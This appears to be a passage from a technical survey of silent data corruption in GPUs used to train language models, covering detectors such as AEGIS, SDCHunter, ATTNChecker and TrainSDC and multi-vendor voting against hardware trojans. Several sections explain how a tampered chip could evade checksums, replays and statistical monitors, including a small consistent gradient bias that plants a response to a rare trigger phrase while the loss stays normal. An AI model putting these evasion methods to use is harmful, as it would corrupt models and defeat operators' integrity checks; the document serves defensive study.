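Every corruption recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. One GPU with a memory fault passed all the offline tests right after a reboot but produced another error a month later. Incidents fell from thirteen in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of faulty GPUs. The system also caught a software bug in which invalid input data made a routine write outside its own memory, so the recomputed results no longer matched.

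To find out what AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues periodically replayed whole training jobs and compared the losses. They also investigated unexpected crashes and NaNs. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main transformer layers, where AEGIS had no sensors. One miss against 18 catches is a good result, but Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other misses. The replays would not have revealed a rare error too small to change the loss visibly.

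### Eight faulty machines

Lei and colleagues also ran a training task ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. Three had faults in matrix multiplication, three in attention and one in normalisation, and the last had the memory fault. AEGIS detected all eight, while the GPU maker's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. No single sensor in AEGIS caught all eight, which supports using several.

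The choice of machines favours AEGIS in two ways. All eight had passed offline stress tests before entering service, so the sample excludes faults that such tests find easily. In another ByteDance study, the same kind of diagnostic caught about 70 percent of faulty GPUs. AEGIS had also originally identified at least one of the eight machines, and probably more, so the comparison partly tested it on faults it had already found.

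In one of the eight, a 768 by 2,048 matrix product had wrong entries at regular intervals, mostly in groups of four. Lei and colleagues traced them to one of the GPU's execution units, number 94, which failed only when its matrix core ran the multiply-and-add instruction. Its vector core gave correct results on the same inputs.

### A tampered GPU

Lei and colleagues built AEGIS to find defective hardware and did not test it against deliberate corruption. The following analysis of the design is not one of their findings.

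A GPU with a hardware trojan could easily evade each sensor. The check vector for the matrix products is a public column of ones, so any error whose rows each sum to zero passes, as with fixed checksums in general. Even without such an error, the trojan can leave the float32 totals correct and change the numbers as the chip stores them. In the attention layer, it can move weight from one token to another within a row of P, as in the swap above. This would let an attacker change which tokens influence the gradient while every column total still agrees.

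The fingerprints fail if the trojan corrupts both runs in the same way. This happens automatically if its trigger is a pattern in the data, as in the tampered traffic-sign accelerator, because the recomputation uses the same data and the trojan produces the same wrong bits again. The replay stage has the same weakness. If a checksum flags a wrong product but the GPU repeats the error exactly on replay, the verifier will treat the error as rounding.

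Sampling also leaves some operations unchecked, and a trojan that can detect when a checksum is running can corrupt only those. Even if the trojan can't detect this, a single corruption escapes when it falls outside the sample. A more basic problem is that the sensors run on the suspect GPU, which could falsely report matching checksums and fingerprints.

Some of this could be fixed. For matrix products, a trusted checker outside the GPU could replace the ones with a secret random vector, as in Freivalds' check. The attention identity does not allow this, because it works without computing P only for the vector of ones. With a random vector r it becomes

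rᵀdV = (Pr)ᵀdO

and the checker would need P, which only the suspect GPU has computed.

The replay could run on another GPU with fairly little data transfer. In data-parallel training, the other replicas hold the same weights, so the first GPU would need to send only a row of X and a row of Y. With 4,096 inputs and outputs in bfloat16, that is 16 kilobytes per task. Using a second GPU would also catch a defect that produces the same error every time. It would not help if both GPUs contained the same trojan, or if the first GPU never flagged the product.

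## Errors outside matrix multiplication: 23 defective GPUs

Checksums and Freivalds' check test matrix products, but many defective GPUs make errors in other operations. Zheng and colleagues recorded the operation in which the first error appeared on each of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Only four GPUs first failed in a plain matrix product, and two more in a linear layer. Another four failed in a routine for mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. Three failed in FlashAttention, and two in a routine that fuses several steps. The routines in these last nine cases mix matrix products with other work, so a matrix checksum covers only part of each. Six GPUs first failed in normalization, averaging or scatter (writing values to positions given by a list of indices), none of which contains a matrix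 product. For the last two GPUs, Zheng and colleagues give only the label "internal implemented".

### Which circuits failed, and when

A GPU has general-purpose arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores, and separate tensor cores for matrix products. Zheng and colleagues took the four GPUs that had first failed on matrix products and repeated those products in six number formats. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and the other 16-bit format, so a checksum on bfloat16 products would not have detected the defects. One GPU failed only in 32-bit arithmetic on the CUDA cores, and one only in 64-bit. The other two failed in both, and also in two tensor-core formats. They suggest that high-precision units fail more often because they are larger and more complex.

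The errors could also depend on the input values. In a test of 32-bit products on three GPUs, two made errors on inputs of any size, and the third did so only within certain ranges of values. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, which later operations can easily absorb. Clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs.

A quarter of the errors appeared in tests before deployment and another quarter in the first two months of service. A further tenth appeared within six months, and the remaining 40 percent after about a year. Once a GPU starts making errors, they usually become more frequent. The manufacturer's analysis suggests the cause is electrical stress from sustained heavy computation, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits.

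The GPUs' error rates on replay range from 100 percent down to one in a hundred million, which makes short synthetic tests unreliable. A hardware diagnostic tool caught 30 percent of the defective GPUs, GPU-Burn (which runs matrix products in a loop) caught 20 percent, and PEPPA-X (which searches for inputs likely to expose faults) caught 37.5 percent. Another ByteDance study reported 70 percent for this kind of hardware diagnostic, which shows how much such figures depend on which GPUs are in the sample.

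### Two wrong indices

Two of the failures involved the integers that tell a program where to read or write data. In the first, a mixture-of-experts layer counted how many tokens each expert would receive and reserved memory for them. A scatter operation then marked each token's expert in a table of zeros and ones. In the simplified code that Zheng and colleagues published, four tokens alternate between experts 0 and 1, so each expert should receive two. The defective GPU filled in the table incorrectly, and the program stopped at a later line because the amount of data did not match the counts.

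That code stops only if the total is wrong. If the GPU leaves out one mark, three tokens arrive instead of the planned four, and the code stops. If the GPU puts the mark in the wrong column, there are still four tokens, so the code continues even though one token goes to the wrong expert.

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the same incident at ByteDance. A one-bit error in a scatter sent a token to the wrong group of experts, and the program failed about 30 operations later, in the backward pass. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand and 30 minutes with OpGuard, a debugging system that compares fingerprints of two runs.

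In the second failure, the GPU computed a remainder incorrectly. The program divides each token's number by the vocabulary size and keeps the remainder, so that the result always points to a row of the embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The wrong remainder pointed outside the table, and the program crashed when it tried to read there. A wrong remainder that still pointed inside the table would have fetched the vector for a different token. In both failures the line that crashed was correct, so engineers first looked for a software bug.

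### SDCHunter: replaying the run on other GPUs

Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, a two-phase tool for finding the GPU responsible after a crash or a jump in the loss. It replays the original training work with the same model, data and sequence of operations, because many defects appear only under those conditions.

In the first phase, SDCHunter splits the GPU groups, each of which holds a copy of the model, into two halves and gives both halves the same data. It hashes the results that successive GPUs within a group pass to each other. Healthy groups produce identical hashes. If two groups disagree and there is no majority, a third replica on spare machines shows which is wrong. Operators then remove the machines in the faulty group and restart training from the last verified copy of the model. The replay takes fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour.

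The second phase runs offline and also takes under an hour. SDCHunter replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, hashes every intermediate result and compares the hashes layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the operation and the GPU.

Hashing everything on the whole cluster would be too slow. In one test, hashing after every GPU routine added 684 percent to the running time, while hashing only at communication boundaries added 4.3 percent. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault by changing the timing on the chip. On two defective GPUs, the error rate fell when Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring. They report an overhead of 3 percent for SDCHunter, and measured 1.1 to 3.9 percent in tests with 50- and 150-billion-parameter models on up to 512 GPUs.

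SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs in production. Its reported 100 percent coverage in production means little, because the comparison set apparently consisted of GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found. It caught 91 percent of artificially injected faults, on average three steps after the error. A GPU that makes an error once in a hundred million replays would probably pass the first phase, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain how SDCHunter catches such a GPU. SDCHunter also starts only after someone notices a symptom.

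OpGuard's continuous mode fingerprints data at communication boundaries, which slows training by at most about 1 percent. It has found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' checks. Fingerprinting every operation instead nearly doubles the running time.

### Why replay needs bitwise determinism

A hash changes completely if one bit of the data changes, so a comparison of hashes can't include a tolerance, and ordinary rounding differences between two healthy runs would look like faults. Comparing losses instead does not solve this, because in one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, changing the number of GPUs from 64 to 128 shifted the loss more than a defective GPU did.

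Differences in results come from the network as well as from threads that finish in a varying order. When GPUs add up their gradients, the communication library chooses a route that suits the current state of the network. If a network card fails, the route changes, so the GPUs add the gradients in a different order and the rounding changes. ByteDance therefore fixes the route and the number of channels. It also fixes the random seeds, switches off automatic tuning of matrix routines, and has rewritten routines whose results depended on thread timing, including those for mixture-of-experts layers.

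These settings stay on during normal training so that a replay repeats the original run. They barely slow training, and debugging time fell by 70 percent. However, rewriting the routines took extra work, and a fixed route presumably reduces speed somewhat when a link degrades. The method also requires GPUs of the same type, since other chips may round differently.

Even a deterministic replay may miss the fault if it runs on fewer machines. Zhou and colleagues report an error that appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the faulty machine was not among those 512. SDCHunter's first phase avoids this by using the whole cluster.

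### Which operations a checksum can test

A linear checksum works when the total of the outputs follows from the totals of the inputs. This holds for a matrix product but not for most of the other operations in a language model:

| Operation | Does a linear checksum apply? | What can replace or supplement it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Yes | Freivalds' check with a secret vector, against tampering |
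| Softmax | No, because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of the exponentials | Identity (each row sums to 1), range limit on the denominator, duplicate computation |
| Normalization | No, because it divides by a number that depends on the data | Identities for the sum and the squares, duplicate computation |
| Activation functions | No, because they bend or cut off each value separately | Duplicate computation, trusted recomputation |
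| Embedding lookup and indexing | Partly: it can test the row that a lookup returns, but not an index that both sides share | Recomputed indices, range limit, token counts before and after routing |
| Token sampling | No, because it picks one token with a random number | Trusted recomputation from the probabilities and the recorded random seed |
| Optimizer step | Partly: the running average of the gradients is linear, but common optimizers then divide by a square root | Range limits on the running averages, duplicate computation |
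| Data movement | Yes, and a copy needs no tolerance because every bit must match | Hash before and after, with a secret key against tampering |

*Strix* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in an open-source accelerator design. It uses checksums for matrix products and on-chip memory, and the row sum for softmax. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so the design checks that the outputs add up to zero. Activation functions run on redundant copies of the circuit. The checks slowed the accelerator by 4 percent on average, compared with 83 to 268 percent for a version that ran matrix products in triplicate. They added 8.7 percent to the area of a large 8-bit design and detected more than 97 percent of injected faults at moderate fault rates.

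Checking that the outputs sum to zero does not catch errors in the standard deviation. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 normalize to −1.22, 0 and 1.22, but if the chip gets the standard deviation wrong and returns −10, 0 and 10, the sum is still zero. Checking that the squares average 1 would catch this. The RMSNorm routine in which two of ByteDance's GPUs failed does not subtract the mean, so its outputs need not sum to zero and only the test on the squares applies.

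### Checksums across the attention layer

Attention combines matrix products with a softmax. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects the six matrix products, which make up 99.3 to 99.7 percent of attention's arithmetic. It checks for infinities, NaNs and extremely large values, since these can stop a model from training. One such value in the key matrix K spoils a column of the scores, and softmax then spreads the error to every row. ATTNChecker therefore groups the products into three sections and checks the first before softmax. Dividing two checksum differences, the usual way to locate an error, fails for a NaN, so ATTNChecker searches for the NaN directly and rebuilds the entry from the checksum and the other entries.

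Liang and colleagues injected one extreme error per run into four small language models, and ATTNChecker corrected every error. It added about 11 percent to the time for attention and 7 percent to the time for a training step. This was an easy test, because one real fault can corrupt several values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found spatially correlated errors that follow the groups of threads a GPU runs together, and ATTNChecker can't repair errors spread over many rows and columns. It also leaves softmax unchecked, because it calculates new checksums from the softmax output, and these match the output even when it is wrong.

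*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also checks softmax, in a single GPU routine. It reuses the checksum of the scores to test the exponentials, because the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials. For example, if a row's scores are 0, −1 and −2 after subtracting the largest, the exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and their product is 0.050, or exp(−3). With more scores the product quickly becomes tiny. For eight scores of −3 it is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and an error that raises one of the exponentials from 0.05 to 1 increases the product only to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The published algorithm compares absolute differences, so it needs an extremely small tolerance to detect such an error.

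The protection checks the softmax denominator, which is 1.503 here, only against a range, in this example 1 to 3. If the chip returns 2.9, the value passes and all the weights come out at about half their correct size. Dai and colleagues accept this because the tokens keep their relative importance, but the network adds the attention output to other values, so its size matters too. The upper limit is the number of tokens, so the range widens as the text gets longer. On an Nvidia A100, the protection increased attention time by 13.9 percent on average. It assumes that only one error occurs at a time.

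The checksum that Titopoulos and colleagues compute on the row totals of V tests only the last matrix product in attention, although they present it as a single check on the whole of attention, including softmax. The circuit uses the same scores and denominator for both the output and the checksum, so the check doesn't test those earlier steps.

This makes their high detection rate hard to explain. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped random bits in the chip's registers, many of which hold the query vectors used to compute the scores. According to their published algorithm, the check should miss errors in those vectors.

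### Corruption in the unchecked part

For accidental defects, the share of arithmetic that a scheme covers is a poor predictor of the share of faults it will catch. Softmax and normalization are a small part of a transformer's computation, but *LENS* (2026) points out that accelerators may need a lot of hardware to keep them from slowing everything else down. More circuitry means more places for a defect. Even so, a partial scheme is useful against accidental defects, because they occur regardless of which parts are checked.

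An attacker who can tamper with any part of the chip will target an unchecked part, and some of the smallest operations give the most control. Whoever controls token sampling can make a model write any text, even if a trusted checker has verified every matrix product. A wrong index in the embedding table changes the words the model receives, and all later calculations are then correct for the wrong input. Tampering with the optimizer step changes the weights permanently. Checking 99 percent of the arithmetic may give no protection against such an attacker, though it still helps against one who can alter only the matrix unit.

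Most of the substitutes in the table also fail against deliberate errors. As with AEGIS, a tampered chip can evade the row-sum identity and repeat the same corruption in a duplicate run. It can also keep a wrong softmax denominator inside its permitted range. SDCHunter's comparison across GPUs would expose a single tampered GPU if that GPU computed its hashes correctly, but the replay never starts if the attack causes no visible symptom. If every replica contains the same trojan, the hashes agree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing replicas can't resolve identical corruption in all of them, but consider this unlikely because real defects are rare and independent.

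Recomputing these operations on a trusted processor closes the gap, as Slalom does for activation functions in its enclave. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of data transfer. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations) produces 67 million scores per layer, or 134 megabytes in bfloat16. Generating one more token adds only about 16 kilobytes per head and layer, and sampling it requires one probability for each vocabulary entry. Recomputing the optimizer step for a model with 70 billion parameters would mean sending 140 gigabytes of gradients to the trusted processor at every training step, even if it already held the weights and running averages.

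## Replica hashes and loss monitoring during training

Recomputing the optimizer step on a trusted processor takes a lot of data transfer. Data-parallel training already repeats this step on every replica, so the operator can compare the replicas' weights instead. This comparison tests an invariant, since the weights match in a healthy run.

Some invariants are exact: replicas have identical weights after each synchronized update, and a replayed step on a deterministic system gives the same bits. A single mismatch proves that something went wrong, though the cause may be software. Other invariants are statistical. In a healthy run, the loss, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient, treated as one long vector) and the largest attention scores usually change smoothly and stay within a range. A sudden jump is a reason to look closer, but an unusual batch of data or a high learning rate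 can cause one even on working hardware.

### Hashing the weights of every replica

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that periodically hashes the weights of every replica and checks that they still match bit for bit. Poolside used it to train two coding models, Laguna M.1 (226 billion parameters, 6,144 Nvidia H200 GPUs) and Laguna XS.2 (33 billion parameters, 2,048 GPUs).

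Poolside does not give the interval. Even a long one would work, because every replica adds the same update at each later step, so a difference between two copies of the weights rarely disappears. The interval mainly determines how many steps the operator has to repeat after a mismatch.

The check misses any error that enters a gradient before the replicas average it. Suppose that two replicas hold a weight of 1.00, that their gradients for it are 0.2 and 0.4, and that the update subtracts a tenth of the average:

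| Error in replica 1 | Weight on replica 1 | Weight on replica 2 | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Before averaging: its gradient is 5.2 instead of 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Yes |
| After averaging: it subtracts 0.04 instead of 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 | No |

Altenbernd and colleagues raise this objection to comparing replicas. It is serious because almost all the arithmetic comes before the averaging. In Laguna M.1's training, the optimizer took less than 1 percent of each step's time.

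Laguna's optimizer, Muon, makes the check somewhat more useful than this figure suggests. Muon passes each averaged gradient through a series of matrix products, called Newton–Schulz iterations, before it updates the weights. The replicas therefore do some of the same matrix multiplication, so the check may eventually expose a GPU with a defective matrix unit even if most of its errors fall in the gradients.

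In one run, Poolside traced corrupted arithmetic to a single machine after the gradient norm had peaked at about one million. The machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, which Poolside attributes to smaller activations. The large norm is a statistical symptom. All replicas compute the norm from the same averaged gradient, so a corrupted norm would not by itself make their hashes differ, although Poolside presents the incident as an example of what hashing catches.

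The hashes also exposed software bugs. Some Newton–Schulz routines were not deterministic, so Poolside switched them to deterministic versions. In another case, the code that saves and restores the optimizer's state left one replica with 64-bit constants while the others used 32-bit ones, and the weights slowly drifted apart. Poolside also found data races, in which the result depends on which of two parallel operations finishes first, and errors in the code that exchanges data between GPUs.

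### Replay and voting on Meta's AMD GPUs

Checking the gradients themselves requires doing the same work twice. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* describes how Meta does this on its AMD MI350X GPUs, tens of thousands of which train models that recommend content and ads. The system computes checksums during a training step, replays the step and flags it if the results differ. It also distinguishes errors on the chip from differences that arise when GPUs exchange data.

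An all-pairs vote then finds the faulty GPU within its host machine. Eight GPUs form 28 pairs. If one GPU is faulty, the seven pairs that include it disagree and the other 21 agree, which identifies it. The system automatically takes the host out of service.

Meta runs the same check on new hosts before they join the training pool, and it catches more than twice as much silent corruption there as AMD's health tool. The paper gives no counts, so it isn't clear how many defective GPUs the check finds or how many both tools miss.

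The vote could also catch a fault that recurs identically on replay, but only if the vote runs on steps that passed the replay. It would not catch two GPUs with the same trojan, because neither would disagree with all its peers.

Meta also compares results across tens of models that it trains on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, at a scale of several thousand GPUs. The training loss differs between manufacturers by no more than 0.3 percent. Normalized entropy, a measure of error in predicting user clicks, differs by about 0.0001. Meta considers a 0.1 percent improvement in this measure hard to achieve in a mature model, so the gap is about a tenth of a change that would matter to Meta. These small differences are good evidence against widespread corruption, but they don't show that the computations were correct, because a defective machine can also produce a normal loss.

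### Errors that leave the loss unchanged

The best evidence comes from real defective hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one, and trained the same model on both. The model had 32 layers similar to those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The software was deterministic, so any difference between the two runs came from the hardware.

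The loss curves were practically identical, but the weights drifted apart, at about the same rate on most machines even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine matched its healthy partner for 450 steps and then quickly diverged. The researchers conclude that the errors only push training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

At any one step, the corrupted gradient differed from the true one by at most 5.1 percent of the true gradient's length. A monitor of the gradient norm would hardly notice this. If the error is at right angles to the true gradient, the new length is

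√(1 + 0.051²) = 1.0013

times the old one, a change of 0.13 percent.

Drift alone does not mean a worse model, since shuffling the training data differently also changes the weights. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. On most of the defective machines, the model did as well as on a healthy one, and its answers changed no more than they did with a different shuffle. On one machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the final model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91 percent.

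*LLM-PRISM* found the same hidden drift in a much larger set of simulated faults. The researchers, several of them at Nvidia, simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 GPU and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. In runs they call "gradual drift", the loss looked normal throughout while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Some of the 355-million-parameter models with this drift did worse than fault-free models on two language tests, though ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the drop.

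### Which errors fade and which persist

Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs with simulated faults, depending on the number format and model size, ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of the fault-free value of 28.54. Faults made no measurable difference when they struck in at most one step in a hundred, but they did damage at one in twenty. When a fault struck at every step in the 16-bit FP16 format, the median perplexity was 28.58, but the worst 5 percent of runs ended at 192 or higher. Faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

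Altenbernd and colleagues found that the effect on their 60-million-parameter model similarly depended on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, its loss was 4.30 both without faults and with one fault per thousand steps. It was 4.33 with one per hundred, 4.77 with one per ten and 7.38 with a fault in every step. Longer faults also did more damage. A fault that lasted one step had no visible effect on the loss 500 steps later, while one that lasted nine steps left it at 4.35.

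Where an error occurs matters as much as how often errors occur. Xia and colleagues trained models of 124 and 135 million parameters, and in one step out of a hundred they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values. They measured both the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end. Errors in the value matrix V and in the feed-forward layers that follow attention caused the largest spikes, but these faded over later, error-free steps. Errors in Q and K caused smaller spikes but did the most lasting damage.

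Softmax explains much of this contrast. It turns even badly corrupted scores into weights between 0 and 1, so the attention output stays a normal size and nothing downstream looks unusual. But the model has attended to the wrong tokens, and the resulting gradients carry that error into its parameters. An error in V doesn't pass through softmax, so a large value stands out in the output.

The studies appear to disagree about faults in the backward pass, partly because their set-ups differed. Altenbernd and colleagues found these faults much more harmful than faults in the forward pass. *LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the weight gradients had little effect, but that errors in the derivatives passed back to earlier layers did real damage. In *LLM-PRISM*, averaging over 16 GPUs divided an error in one weight gradient by 16, while Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU. An error in the derivatives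 spreads into the gradients of all the earlier layers before any averaging takes place.

Some errors persist because they corrupt the optimizer's stored state. AdamW, a common optimizer, divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If one enormous gradient makes this average infinite, the update becomes zero and the parameter stops learning. Gradient clipping usually prevents this by shrinking the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit, such as 1. But this also shrinks the correct part of the gradient. If an error raises the norm from 2 to a million, clipping multiplies everything by one millionth, leaving almost nothing but the error. If the norm is infinite, the multiplier is zero. One defective GPU can then erase a step's work on every replica, and the optimizer continues on momentum from earlier steps.

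### Monitors that look for jumps

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector around the size of the updates, because a corrupted gradient does harm only through the update it produces. For each group of parameters, the detector calculates the root mean square of AdamW's updates, and R is the largest of these values. It compares the change in R since the last step, ΔR, with the average change μ early in training. It raises an alarm if

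ΔR > μ / (α·√ΔG)

where ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm and α sets the sensitivity. At α = 0.05, R must jump by more than 20μ if the norm has risen by 1, but by only 2μ if the norm has risen by 100. An infinite or NaN norm always raises an alarm. The program then recomputes the step before it continues.

With one fault per hundred steps, the 60-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.61 after 10,000 steps. In the same test, the loss rose from 3.25 to 3.37 with 350 million parameters and from 3.26 to 3.34 with 1.3 billion. With detection and recomputation, all three models returned to their fault-free loss. The detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs and slowed training by about 1 percent or less. However, the recomputed steps were always free of faults, which might not be the case with a permanent defect.

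Xia and colleagues compared several monitors on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model under much harsher conditions. They injected a fault into nearly all 814 training steps and corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values each time. Their own system, TrainSDC, includes the duplicate computation of Q and K.

| Protection | Rise in perplexity, 10 values | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 values | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
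| None | 4.04 | Training failed | None |
| Alarm on loss spikes | 4.03 | 27.6 | About 0% |
| Alarm on NaN or infinity | 4.04 | 28.6 | About 0% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 2.49 | 1.25 | 12.1% |
| TrainSDC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.65% |

Loss and NaN alarms did not help against the smaller faults. The update detector worked better against large faults than small ones, and in this test it slowed training far more than its designers had measured. TrainSDC's lead is partly due to the test, because Xia and colleagues designed the method for exactly this kind of transient fault and replayed flagged steps without faults.

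For the rest of the forward pass, TrainSDC compares activation statistics across replicas. The replicas process different data, so their activations can't match exactly, but a given layer should change the typical size of its activations by a similar factor on all of them. The system flags a replica whose factor is far from the median of the others. Together with the duplicate Q and K computation, this check caught 43 percent of the forward-pass faults when 10 values were wrong and 86 percent when 100,000 were.

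TrainSDC reduces the harm from backward-pass errors but does not detect them. It multiplies the loss by 2^15, which scales every gradient by the same factor, and divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update. Gradients are usually tiny. A gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent code 01101011 in bfloat16, and flipping the fourth bit from 0 to 1 makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the code is 01111010, and flipping the same bit makes the value 65,536 times smaller, so the optimizer loses only one small contribution. The leading bit is still 0, so a flip there remains dangerous.

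### A small, consistent, deliberate bias

Statistical monitors must tolerate normal variation between training steps, so they are best at catching errors much larger than that variation. Accidental exponent flips often cause errors that large, but an attacker can keep each error small and make them all point in the same direction.

Suppose an attacker adds a constant bias of 0.01σ to the averaged gradient along some direction, where σ is the gradient's standard deviation in that direction. No single step looks unusual. Over T steps, however, the bias adds up to 0.01σ·T, while the random variation partly cancels and grows only as σ·√T. The two are equal after 10,000 steps, and after 100,000 the bias is about three times as large. With 1,000 replicas, averaging divides an error on one replica by 1,000 but also divides the random variation by √1,000, so an attacker who controls one replica needs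 to add an error only about a third as large as the normal variation in that replica's gradient.

This calculation leaves out the effect of later gradients, which will counteract the bias if it raises the loss. An attacker would therefore aim for a change that the training data do not test, such as a wrong response to a rare trigger phrase. The loss would then stay normal even if the attack succeeded.

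An attacker could also exploit gaps in the detectors. In Altenbernd and colleagues' rule, ΔG is zero whenever the gradient norm falls or stays the same. This makes the threshold infinite, so no finite change in the updates can raise an alarm. TrainSDC compares the size of activations between replicas, and an attacker can change their direction without changing their size. It also samples only four of the Llama model's 16 layers.

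None of the four studies tested a deliberate bias. The closest evidence comes from the runs with gradual drift, which show that small, repeated errors can change a model while its loss looks normal. But those errors were accidental, so the runs can't show how much an attacker could achieve by choosing the errors.

An exact comparison could catch even a tiny bias if another, trustworthy chip repeated the work before the gradients were averaged. ByteDance's SDCHunter makes such comparisons only after a visible symptom appears. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* proposes a permanent "shadow" replica, which would repeat the work of one chosen replica at each step and compare the two gradients. With 1,000 replicas, this would add about 0.1 percent to the computation and check each replica once every 1,000 steps on average. A GPU with a persistent bias would soon be checked,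 but one that corrupted a single step would go undetected 999 times out of 1,000. Aggregation rules that limit the influence of any one gradient can reduce the harm from undetected errors.

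## Replication across chips of different makes

A shadow replica catches defective GPUs because two chips seldom have the same defect, but it misses a trojan that both chips contain. Repeating the work on a chip from another manufacturer makes a shared trojan less likely.

### Two copies or three

Comparing two copies of a computation can reveal a disagreement but not which copy is wrong. With three copies, the operator can accept the answer that at least two of them share. Each extra copy takes as much computation as the original.

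Two copies are enough if the system can safely stop when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs, running on separate microprocessors, control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew uses backup procedures. In neural network training, the operator can discard a step on which the copies disagree and run it again.

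The rule for accepting an answer also matters. Suppose that each chip has a 1 percent chance of containing a trojan, independently of the others, and that all the trojans give the same wrong answer:

| Rule | Chance of accepting a wrong answer | Chance that the chips disagree and the work stops |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1% | 0% |
| Two chips must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0% |
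| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 3% |

A majority vote among three chips lets work continue when one chip is bad, but it accepts wrong answers three times as often as a comparison of two chips, because any two bad chips can outvote the good one and there are three such pairs. A unanimous rule blocks a wrong answer as long as one chip is good, but a single bad chip can stop the work.

If all the chips are of the same make and their shared design contains the trojan, they all return the same wrong answer under every rule. The chance of accepting it is then 1 percent, no matter how many copies the operator runs.

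### SAFER PATH: voting on every memory access

*SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a way to run software safely on processors that may contain trojans. The three worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, which could not guarantee that the commercial chips in military equipment were free of trojans. Three processors run the same program in step, and a small trusted circuit between them and the memory compares their requests whenever they read or write. If at least two requests match, the circuit carries out that request, and if all three differ, it cancels them and resets the processors.

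Voting can't stop a trojan from leaking data in other ways, such as through the chip's power consumption. The program therefore keeps moving between banks of three processors, so each processor runs only fragments of it. Before a move, the current bank saves its working data to memory. The circuit then disconnects that bank and connects another, chosen pseudo-randomly, which loads the data and continues the program.

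Beaumont and colleagues' prototype had 30 processors in ten banks, all on one field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure as different circuits. They tested it on a program that expands a 128-bit encryption key. With 44 moves, no processor had access to more than 32 bits of the key at a time, but the program ran 2.3 times slower. Voting alone did not slow the program, although it used three processors to do the work of one.

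The trusted circuit for all 30 processors used 1,096 of the FPGA's logic elements, compared with 2,516 for a single processor. A circuit this small is much easier to build and inspect than a whole processor.

When Beaumont and colleagues made one processor in a bank misbehave, the program continued correctly, but the wrong request went through when they altered two in the same way. The design therefore depends on using different processors within each bank. The researchers assume that independent companies would design the processors with different tools and make them in different factories, but the 30 in the prototype were identical copies.

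### Commercial processors with different designs

Processors that match to the clock cycle but come from independent designers are hard to buy. In *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2013) dropped the requirement for cycle-level matching, so an operator could combine commercial off-the-shelf processors from different families, such as ARM, x86 and SPARC. An attacker would then have to tamper with several unrelated designs or supply chains.

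These processors run different machine code at different speeds, so the trusted circuit can't compare them at every clock cycle. Instead, each processor puts its shared-memory requests in a "message box". The circuit waits until all the boxes are full, compares the requests and carries them out once. The programmer must make sure that every version of the program makes the same requests in the same order.

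The prototype had four groups of three processors, and the three processors in each group had different architectures. A program that finds the prime numbers below 5,000 took 732 seconds on the slowest processor alone and 1,436 seconds on a group of three with voting. The doubling comes from the message boxes, since the slowest processor's speed is already included in the 732 seconds. The slowdown compared with the fastest processor would be larger. Each line of the program needed about 200 requests, and each request took the slowest processor about 330 clock cycles. Accelerators could avoid most of this delay by comparing results only once per layer or training step.

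This version required all three processors to agree, so one or two tampered processors could not change the output. Any one of them could still halt the system. The design did not protect the memory or the input and output chips. All twelve processors were circuits on a single FPGA, so a trojan in the FPGA could have affected all of them.

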